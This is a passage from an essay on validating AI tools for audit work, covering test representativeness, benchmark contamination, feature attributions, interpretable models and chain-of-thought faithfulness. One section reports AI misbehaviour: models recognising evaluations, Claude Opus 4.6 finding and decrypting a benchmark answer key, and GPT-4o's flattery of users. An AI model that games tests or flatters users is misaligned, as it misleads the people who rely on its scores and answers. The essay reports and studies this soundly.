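300 / 0.95 ≈ 316

which implies about 16 missed contracts. With only 200 test cases, the tool's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%, so the number missed could be between about 9 and 30. (Chance variation among the client's own contracts widens this a little.) A clean sample of 300 unflagged contracts left up to 95 misses possible, and getting that limit down to 30 by sampling alone would take about 900. Validation can therefore save a great deal of reading, and the firm can reuse the study for its next client.

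All of this depends on the test cases being representative of the client's contracts. Otherwise, the system can perform much worse in use than in testing, as happened with a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic, its developer, reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The tool raised alerts in 18% of all stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

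The manager's clean sample gives weak protection against such a failure because it could easily miss a fall in performance from 95% to 85%, though it would reveal a collapse.

The known answers must also be right. If the two readers overlooked 20 further clauses that the tool also missed, the study would record that the tool found 190 out of 200 (95%) when it actually found 190 out of 220 (86%). People and tools are both likely to miss the same awkwardly drafted clauses, so a study of this kind will probably overstate the share that the tool finds.

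An overall rate can also conceal poor performance on one group. Suppose 180 of the 200 contracts were ordinary digital files, of which the tool found 179 (99%), and 20 were poor scans, of which it found 11 (55%). At a client where half the contracts with the clause are scans, the tool would find only about 77%. Even the 55% is uncertain, because with only 20 scans the true rate could be anything from about a third to three quarters. The firm would have to decide in advance which groups matter and collect enough of each. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found large gaps between groups in *Gender Shades* (2018), a test of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

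Some figures, such as the share of flags that are correct, depend on how common the clause is in a client's contracts, even if the tool performs exactly as before. In the study, 190 of the tool's 208 flags (91%) were correct. If a client had 10,000 contracts and only 100 contained the clause, the same tool would find 95 of them and wrongly flag 99 others, so about half its flags would be wrong.

Finally, the firm has to freeze the model, its instructions (the prompt), the settings, and the software that converts files to text, and it needs fresh cases for the final test. Suppose the staff try 20 prompts on the 200 contracts and keep the best. If every prompt really finds 90% of the clauses and their errors are independent, the winner will score about 94% by luck. Something similar happens with public rankings of models. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*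 (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on one popular ranking before releasing its Llama 4 models.

### Why language models are harder to validate

A credit model learns from the bank's own records, so a validator can make sure that the test cases were not among them. A language model learns from a large part of the public internet, often including the test questions. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam looked for signs of this in SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in published software. They gave models the description of a fault without the code and asked which file needed changing. The best model named the right file 76% of the time, but none exceeded 53% on software outside the benchmark. The gap suggests that the models remembered some of the projects, although it does not show how much this raised their scores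 for fixing the faults.

An audit firm has an advantage in testing a model because its clients' contracts are mostly private, and so less likely to be in the model's training data. It should be wary of public collections such as CUAD, a set of 510 commercial contracts labelled by lawyers, because the model may have been trained on both the contracts and the labels.

Models can also do well on a test for reasons that do not carry over to slightly different questions. Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 68 medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. The accuracy of six models fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points. All six models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. The changed format may also be harder for people. But a drop of 38 points makes it hard to believe that the original score measured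 medical reasoning.

Wording matters too, although researchers disagree on how much. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that changing only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, could shift one model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. Andong Hua and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this sensitivity comes from crude scoring, for example when a program rejects a correct answer because it is phrased differently. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found much less variation with better scoring. The firm can reduce the problem by validating the exact prompt it uses, but it can't control how the contracts are worded.

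A more practical difficulty is that the model can change after the study. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that its standard evaluations and user trials had looked good, though some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. None of the tests it used to approve releases checked for flattery.

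Performance can change even when nobody means to change the model. Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults degraded some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. An audit firm could have requested a fixed version of the model and still received worse answers during that period. A firm can partly protect itself by running the same few hundred known contracts through the tool each day it uses it and investigating any answer that changes.

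Lastly, a model may be able to detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions only then, so the results were a poor guide to what the cars emitted on the road. Language models can pick up on similar cues without being programmed to. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from evaluations and real use, and asked them to identify which came from evaluations. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

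In 2026, Anthropic reported on a test of Claude Opus 4.6 using BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. On two questions, the model worked out that it was probably in an evaluation, identified which one, and then found and decrypted the answer key. On nine others, it came across leaked answers.

Two questions out of 1,266 barely affect a score. Most of the worry about models recognizing tests concerns safety tests, where a model might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. There is little reason to expect a model to read contracts more carefully in a test. A more likely problem is that someone has tidied up the test contracts, while the real ones are messy. To guard against both problems, the firm can mix contracts with known answers into the client's real batch, in the same file formats, and check how many the tool gets right.

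### The argument that reliability is enough

A firm that does all of this well knows how often the tool errs and on what, but not why the tool flagged any particular contract. Several philosophers argue that the firm does not need to know why.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that medicine should put careful testing of accuracy ahead of explainability, and should confine each AI system to the task for which it has passed the test. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still unclear. They were justified in prescribing both drugs because experience and trials showed that they helped, whereas explanations have often misled doctors.

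A heart drug trial supports his point about explanations. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors gave drugs to suppress them. The reasoning was clear and plausible, and a reviewer who had only followed it would have approved the treatment. But Debra Echt and colleagues (1991) reported that in a randomised trial of two such drugs, 63 of the 755 patients on them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

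Juan Durán and Nico Formanek give the argument a more general basis in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. People reliably recognise their friends' faces, for example, without being able to say how. Durán and Formanek apply the idea to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. They name four sources of evidence that a computational process is reliable, none of which requires anyone to follow the computation from input to output: verification and validation, robustness analysis (whether results survive changes in the assumptions), a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

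Durán and Karin Jongsma extended this to medical AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They argue that reliability can justify a doctor in believing an opaque system's result but doesn't settle whether to act on it, which depends partly on the patient's values and interests.

In Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if the person who holds it doesn't know that the process behind it is reliable. A professional who signs an analysis needs more than that, because the file must let another professional see the basis for the conclusion. Validation can therefore stand in for following the reasoning only if there is documented evidence that the method is reliable for the present use, and most of the difficulty lies in providing that evidence.

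### From an average to a single case

Suppose the tool has cleared contract 4,127, a scan, and we want to know the chance that it missed the clause. Among contracts that contain the clause, the study found a miss rate of 5% overall and 45% for scans. The rate might be higher still for scans with handwritten changes, but the study included only one. Every contract belongs to many groups with different error rates, and the narrowest groups, whose members resemble it most, have the fewest test cases. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised this as a general objection to reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998): the theory has no rule for choosing which description of a process to use when measuring its reliability.

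How much this matters depends on what the professional signs. An error rate is the right kind of support for the manager's statement about 10,000 contracts, as long as that statement allows a tolerance. A 99% success rate also gives an engineer signing for one bridge, or a doctor deciding on one patient's operation, good reason to expect the answer to be right. But it doesn't let them recognise the one case in 100 where it is wrong, so they also need some check on the case itself.

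The other worry is that a method's reliability may not carry over to new cases, and here following the reasoning can have an advantage over testing. In the 1990s, researchers built several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) report that a neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for a standard statistical model. But another model in the project, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often in those hospitals, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive. The team decided against using the neural network on patients because it had probably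 learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see.

Testing on past patients would not have caught this, because the test data came from the same hospitals with the same treatment. London can reply that the models were validated for the wrong task, since the tests showed only that they could predict deaths under existing care, not that they could decide who needs care. That seems right, but the proper validation would have been a trial in which some asthma patients went home, which would have been more expensive than reading the rule and could have killed some of them.

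John Zech and colleagues (2018) found a less dramatic case in models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. One model had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospital systems that supplied its training data, but 0.815 on images from a third. The networks could also identify an image's hospital system with almost perfect accuracy. Since pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals than in others, a model could improve its score by recognising the hospital. Testing revealed the drop only because the researchers had images from outside the training hospitals.

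London's comparison with drugs is weaker here than it looks, because a language model's validation goes out of date sooner than a drug trial. Aspirin stays the same molecule and human bodies change slowly, so a trial remains informative for a long time. A language model may change next month, and the documents it reads can change with each client.

### Human experts are opaque too

Professionals already rely on people whose reasoning they cannot inspect. ISA 620, for example, lets auditors rely on an actuary. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues ask whether demanding more of machines is a double standard. We accept a judge's or doctor's reasons in terms of beliefs and goals, without an account of their brain activity, even though those reasons may not be the real causes of the decision. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations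 at this level should be enough for algorithms too.

There is good evidence that people's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) describe an experiment in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about quality, and nobody mentioned position. Experts can also be inconsistent. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein report in *Noise* (2021) that when underwriters at an insurance company priced the same risks separately, the prices set by any two of them typically differed by 55%. The company's executives had expected about 10%.

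So it would be wrong to reject a tool just because its reasoning is hidden. But Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, arguing that we may need to know how an algorithm is built, not just what reasons could be given for its output. Professional practice partly supports them, because a human expert's hidden reasoning is only part of what a reviewer deals with.

The reviewer can question a human expert. Even if an actuary's account of a past judgement is partly invented, the auditor can ask what would happen to the pension liability if people lived two years longer, and check the answer against the figures. The actuary can also tell the auditor what they didn't look at. A language model will answer the same questions, often fluently, but its answers are of little use without evidence that they reflect what the model did.

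Licensing is hard to replace because a professional exam tests only a small part of the job and relies on the fact that human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can answer difficult questions about revenue recognition can almost certainly notice that a page is missing. Bedi's results with altered exam questions suggest that this inference is much less safe for a model. A tool's exam result is evidence only of how well it answers exam questions, so the firm has to test its other abilities separately.

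An expert who gets it wrong can lose clients, money and the licence to practise, and so has a reason to admit doubt or refuse the work. A model faces none of these losses. The firm can negotiate with the supplier over who pays for errors, as Steptoe advises banks to do, which gives the supplier an incentive to be careful but does not make the model more likely to flag doubt about a particular contract.

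Perhaps the most important difference is that reviewers know what mistakes people tend to make, so they look for transposed digits, optimistic assumptions and signs of rushed work. Models make some of the same mistakes, but also some that no reviewer would think to look for. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev et al., 2025) reports that adding an irrelevant remark to maths problems, that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. A fault in a popular model could also affect every firm that uses it, whereas a valuer's blind spot affects only that valuer's clients. The Federal Reserve asks banks to consider such aggregate risk when several of their own models share data or assumptions, but a bank has little way of knowing which models its competitors use.

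The tool is much easier to test than an actuary, who would never agree to such extensive testing. A firm can quickly have the tool value 2,000 pension schemes with known answers, repeat the exercise with one assumption changed, and run it again a month later to check whether the results have shifted. Auditors can accept thin evidence of an actuary's accuracy because they can question the actuary, who is licensed and liable for the work, and because they know the errors actuaries tend to make. They have much less of that support with a tool, so its validation has to be far more thorough than any they would ask of a person.

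## Can feature attributions serve as evidence for a reviewer?

An auditor who doubts an actuary's figure can ask which assumptions drove it. For a machine-learning model, a feature attribution offers a rough equivalent by giving each input, or "feature", a number for its share in one output. It is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after the model has given its answer. Validation gives a reviewer only error rates over many cases, so reliable attributions would add grounds for accepting or doubting a particular result.

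These methods suit tables better than long documents, so this section uses a second invented case. Each journal entry in a company's books has a date, a time, an amount, the accounts affected and the person who posted it. Auditors search the entries for signs of fraud, such as a late-night posting or a round amount. Suppose a tool gives one entry a risk score of 0.9 and the auditor wants to know why.

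### LIME: a simple formula for one neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME treats the model as a closed box and approximates its behaviour near a single case. For the journal entry, it would make perhaps 5,000 altered copies, each with some features switched off, and run the tool on every copy. Copies that resemble the original get more weight. LIME then fits a short linear formula to the weighted scores, and the coefficients of that formula are the explanation. In symbols, it looks for the formula g that minimises

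L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the tool, π is the weighting by closeness, L is the weighted squared difference between the scores from f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity (in practice, a cap on the number of features).

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example where this worked well. A program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of posts kept back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. The accuracy test could not reveal this problem because the test posts had the same headers. A simple word count could then confirm what LIME had shown. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

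The approximation can also be poor. If the model's scores change abruptly even close to the case, there may be no linear formula that fits them, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, although the user can measure the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty. One is that the altered copies are random, so two runs on the same entry can give different coefficients. Another is the user's choice of how quickly the weights fall with distance.

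### SHAP: dividing up the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a method from game theory. In the 1950s, Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a joint profit among players who had contributed to it in different combinations. SHAP treats the features as the players and the score as the profit. It starts from a base value, the score one would expect knowing nothing about the entry, then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected score. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. For feature i, the result is

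φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

If the base value is 0.1 and the entry scores 0.9, the attributions must add up to 0.8. They might be +0.5 for the time, +0.4 for the amount and −0.1 for the person who posted it. With 20 features there are more than a million groups of features, so the software usually estimates the attributions from a sample of those groups.

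SHAP owes part of its reputation to a theorem. Lundberg and Lee list three properties that an attribution should have. The attributions plus the base value should equal the model's output. A missing feature should get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution should not fall. The theorem shows that among methods that add up feature contributions, only Shapley values have all three properties.

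But the theorem takes v as given, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, and somebody has to decide what it means for a feature to be unknown. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), the reference is typically the model's average output or its output for a chosen baseline input. The attributions explain the difference from that reference. An entry posted at 11 p.m. may get a large attribution for its time if the reference is the average output for all of the client's entries, and almost none if it is the average for the night shift's entries. Both numbers would be correct, so a file that records an attribution without its reference is incomplete.

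### Two rules with the same attributions

Suppose the tool uses one of two rules. The AND rule flags an entry if it is late *and* round, and the OR rule flags it if it is late *or* round. The entry under review is both, and the baseline entry is neither.

| Entry | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither late nor round | 0 | 0 |
| Only late | 0 | 1 |
| Only round | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features, lateness and roundness, there are two orders to average. Under the AND rule, the feature revealed first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each averages 0.5. Under the OR rule, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each again averages 0.5.

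The attributions are identical, but the rules disagree about an entry that is only late. This could easily matter in an audit. If the auditor finds that the clock was wrong and somebody posted the entry at noon, only the OR rule still gives a reason to flag it.

Other settings can distinguish the two rules. Suppose 10% of the client's entries are late and 10% are round, independently of each other, and the baseline is the average entry. Under the AND rule, the base value is 0.01 and each feature's attribution is 0.495, while under the OR rule they are 0.19 and 0.405. A reviewer who already knew that the tool used one of these two rules could tell from these figures which one it was, but a reviewer of an opaque tool doesn't have a short list of possible rules to choose from.

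LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the entries. If it weights all four kinds of entry equally, it also gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both rules. If it puts nearly all the weight on the entry itself and the two that differ from it in one feature, both coefficients are near 1 for AND and near 0 for OR. The zeros are accurate in a sense, since removing either feature alone would not clear an OR flag, but a reader could easily take them to mean that the tool had used neither feature.

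Some versions of SHAP also report how pairs of features interact, which would separate the rules too. But 20 features make 190 pairs, and some interactions involve three or more features. The easiest way to tell the rules apart is to run the tool on an entry that is late but not round.

### Why the problem is general

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove something similar for a large class of models in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks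 that adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the case.

Suppose a reviewer wants to decide from the attributions alone whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score. For any decision rule the reviewer might use, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here, sensitivity is the worst-case chance of a correct answer among models where the score goes up, and specificity is the worst-case chance among models where it goes down. A reviewer who is right at least 80% of the time about the first group cannot guarantee being right more than 20% of the time about the second. Someone who ignored the attributions and answered "up" 80% of the time would do just as well.

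The proof constructs different models that receive the same attributions. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution value, Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build a model that has both. They fix the model's behaviour near the case and change it further away, where some of the baseline lies, until the attribution reaches the desired value. Changing the baseline therefore doesn't solve the problem, because other pairs of models will then share attributions. The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to be changed in this way. Plain linear models are not, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

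Bilodeau and colleagues also found this problem in models that were not built to confuse SHAP. For a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, they calculated that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time on average, under a condition on the baseline. They also tested real neural networks on five tables and three sets of images, training ten networks per dataset and examining 20 cases for each. They moved each feature up and down to see how the output responded, and compared this with what the attributions implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients (the slope of the output with respect to each feature) sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

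The networks were small and the tests covered only changes near each case, so SHAP failed at a task its formula does not directly address. SHAP compares a case with a baseline, which is closer to what an auditor wants when looking for entries that stand out from the rest. The danger is reading that comparison as a prediction of what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a published analysis of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. Values near zero do not justify that conclusion.

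Their alternative is to query the model directly, as with the entry that is late but not round. In one example with ten features and a limit on how sharply the output can change, a test using about 20,000 runs detects a model's sensitivity to small changes more than 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A small journal model could probably complete those runs in seconds, but a language model reading whole contracts would be far slower and more expensive.

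*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also reports a positive result for attributions to groups of features. If a rule flags items that are both late and round, a grouped attribution could credit the flag to the two features together, which describes the rule better than giving each feature half the credit.

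### When explanations disagree

An auditor who runs several attribution methods for extra assurance may find that they disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen an applicant's bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

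"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six feature attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset had seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, had scored for their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. When the methods ranked the top 11 words in news articles, most pairs put the same word in the same place less than 10% of the time. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

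Even a fairly high agreement score between two attribution methods can also mean little. One measure used on the COMPAS data was the share of features that two methods had in common among their top five. The data has only seven features, so two random choices of five would overlap by 71% on average.

Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. For the AND rule, 0.5 from SHAP and nearly 1 from a tightly weighted LIME are both correct. A bigger concern is how people choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to another group of practitioners and researchers and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%), that one explanation matched intuition better (32%), and that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tables (23%). An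 auditor who picks the explanation that matches intuition will rarely learn anything unexpected from it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that feature attribution methods agree more. The greater agreement could reflect a real improvement if the training makes the model simpler around each case. But a reviewer should not count two methods as independent evidence when the developer trained the model to make them agree.

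### Plausible explanations of untrained models

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these maps depend on the network at all. One test replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. Another trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

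When the network's weights were randomized, the maps from simple gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly did. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result, because the signs of its values soon lost any relation to the original but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues point out that some of these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any trained model. A reviewer who saw the bird's outline highlighted might have thought that the network was using the right part of the picture.

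These tests did not include LIME or SHAP, and a later paper questions the testing method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the results depend on the task and the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the tests. So a single pass or failure does not settle whether an explanation method works. An audit firm could still apply the idea to its own tool by scrambling the model, running the explanation software again, and seeing whether staff can tell the new explanations from the real ones.

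All of this concerns honest mistakes, but research that Krishna and colleagues cite shows that people can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

### The FRC's journal-testing example

In June 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published its first guidance on AI. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) defines explainability as the extent to which people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, though not necessarily its inner workings. The FRC accepts that suitable explanations, particularly for neural networks, may be "approximate or post hoc". The FRC (2025) noted when announcing the guidance that the right level of explainability varies with context and that the document creates no new requirements.

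The FRC's worked example uses attributions for a limited purpose. A fictional firm, XYZ LLP, audits a listed retailer, ABC PLC, and has built a tool to find unusual journal entries. The firm considers using either statistical techniques that adapt to each dataset or a neural network trained on the client's own entries. If it chooses the network, it adds techniques such as SHAP or LIME, knowing that they describe how inputs relate to outputs and not the network's internal processing. The auditors need to know which features made an entry stand out so that they can choose suitable follow-up work.

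The model may miss transactions posted to odd accounts if the client consistently posts them that way, because they are not unusual for that client. The firm therefore combines the model with fixed rules, including one for account combinations that its technical specialists consider suspicious. It experiments with data to decide how much weight each check carries and what total score counts as high risk.

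On the audit, the team first checks that the ledger is complete and accurate and has the necessary fields. It then runs the tool and investigates every high-risk entry. For entries that the model flagged as unusual, the team must also understand why flagging them was reasonable. Some stand out because their amounts are uncommon for entries with the same description and posting time. The team checks these amounts and finds them correct.

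The team then considers whether, if the flagged amounts are right, the *other* entries with that description might be the odd ones. It examines those entries, which the tool had not selected, and finds that the transactions are genuine but somebody recorded their descriptions incorrectly. The team concludes that none of the entries is fraudulent, and documents why it believes the wrong descriptions are confined to the entries it found.

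In this example, the team uses the explanation to decide where to look, and the follow-up work provides the evidence that the entries are genuine. Taking the explanation at face value would have misled the team, because the amounts were fine and the descriptions were wrong. An inaccurate explanation of a flagged entry would probably waste some time or send the team to the wrong document first, but the team would still have to establish whether the entry was genuine.

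The explanation in the FRC's example is also more informative than what LIME or SHAP ordinarily gives. The team learned that an amount was unusual *for that description at that time*, which is a combination of features, like the AND rule. A standard attribution would give separate numbers for the amount, the description and the time, and the team would have to guess that the three mattered in combination. The team could check the guess by changing the description and rerunning the tool.

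Attributions give much less protection for the entries that the tool does not flag. Nobody follows those up individually, so the firm needs validation and sampling to find out how many fraudulent entries the tool misses. The FRC expects the audit file to state whether a tool helps to assess risk, to obtain audit evidence, or both. An attribution can be good enough for assessing risk, where it only has to suggest what to check next. If a tool rates a customer's debt as doubtful and the auditor wants to use the rating itself as evidence, a SHAP chart adds little because quite different models could have produced the same chart, even though it may look like the basis for a judgement that the file needs. FRC guidance issued in March 2026 treats misreading a correct output as a risk in its own right, according to ACCA's *AI related risks in audit*.

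For the 10,000 sales contracts, attributions would help in much the same way as quotations, by pointing the manager to a passage to read. But the features are now thousands of words whose effects depend heavily on each other. For example, adding "not" to "may reject" reverses its meaning. Krishna and colleagues found poor agreement even on short news texts, which is not encouraging for whole contracts.

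### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that high-stakes users should avoid the problem by using models that are interpretable from the start, such as a short list of rules or a formula with a few meaningful terms. A reviewer of such a model could read whether a rule joins its conditions with AND or OR.

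Rudin's main argument is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, one could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while using different features. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted its own formula to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with those two factors, because the real model seems to have a different shape from ProPublica's formula.

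A defender of LIME could argue that an approximation can be useful without being right everywhere. This argument holds for the FRC's journal tool, where somebody checks each flagged entry, but it is weaker for a judge who has only a risk score and an explanation of it.

Simple models also make it easier to check the inputs. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does.

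Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires opacity, at least for tables with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Her team could read the results, which helped them find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

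More recent comparisons mostly support her for tabular data, with some large exceptions. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews earlier work, including a study of 16 classification tasks in drug research where opaque models were only slightly more accurate than interpretable ones. Another study in the review, on public policy, found no direct trade-off, but also that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

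*XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. On one dataset, a decision tree scored 0.787 and XGBoost, a popular opaque method, scored 0.815. On another, the tree scored 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638. Logistic regression, which banks have long used for credit, did about as well as XGBoost on one dataset (0.701 against 0.716) but very badly on another (0.358 against 0.974). The paper's own neural network, which its developers class as fully interpretable, came within about 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets. It is less clear whether an auditor would find it as easy to read as a decision tree.

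*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes models that predict from labelled examples and show how much weight each example carried. Over 55 datasets, they were right 82.8% to 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the best opaque version, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, it amounts to about 50 extra errors in 10,000 cases. A reviewer could usefully look up the examples that carried the most weight, but a neural network still determines which examples count as similar.

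*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The best methods for predicting quantities were symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula, and explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each feature and sometimes a few for pairs of features. An auditor can plot each curve and see, for example, how the risk score rises with the hour of posting. Methods that force a model to be very compact took significantly longer to train, which would matter little to a firm that trains a model once a year.

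An audit firm should therefore try a readable model for its journal tool before it accepts an opaque one, and measure any loss of accuracy on its own data. A readable model may not help staff catch more errors. A study that Krishna and colleagues cite found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing mistakes. But a reviewer who can read the model can see how it treats a late entry whose amount is not round, without relying on an approximation.

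Nobody has a comparably readable model that can interpret 10,000 differently worded contracts, but the firm can keep the opaque part small. It can use the language model only to extract facts, then flag contracts using a short written rule that the manager can read.

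## Is a language model's written reasoning a reliable record of how it reached its answer?

Most current language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model itself produces this text, unlike a LIME or SHAP attribution, and the text may influence the answer because the model generates each word based on the words before it.

Suppose the contract tool flags contract 212 and gives this reasoning: clause 14.2 lets the customer reject the goods within 30 days of delivery, the goods were delivered on 20 December, and the period therefore ran until 19 January, after the year end. The manager can treat this text as an argument and check each step against the contract and the calendar. If the steps are correct, the flag is right, regardless of how the tool arrived at it.

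The manager could also treat the text as a record of what caused the flag, which is riskier. Perhaps last year's auditors saved the contract in a folder called "revenue adjustments", and the tool tends to flag anything from that folder. The argument about clause 14.2 would still be correct, but the text would leave out the real cause. The omission does no harm for contract 212, but the tool may miss a contract with the same clause in an ordinary folder, even though its reasoning on contract 212 suggests that it looks for such clauses.

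If the written reasoning for an unflagged contract includes the claim that no clause gives a right of rejection, the manager has to read the contract to check it. The manager could skip that work only by trusting the reasoning as a record of a proper search.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for it. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite could change the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning. The text must include every important cause, though not every internal computation. And the reasoning must be sound, meeting the normal standards of logic or law. Soundness is an odd condition for a record, because a text that accurately reports a model's bad reasoning is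 still faithful. Barez and colleagues concede that a model can reason incorrectly, but they still list soundness as necessary. For a reviewer, soundness is part of assessing the argument.

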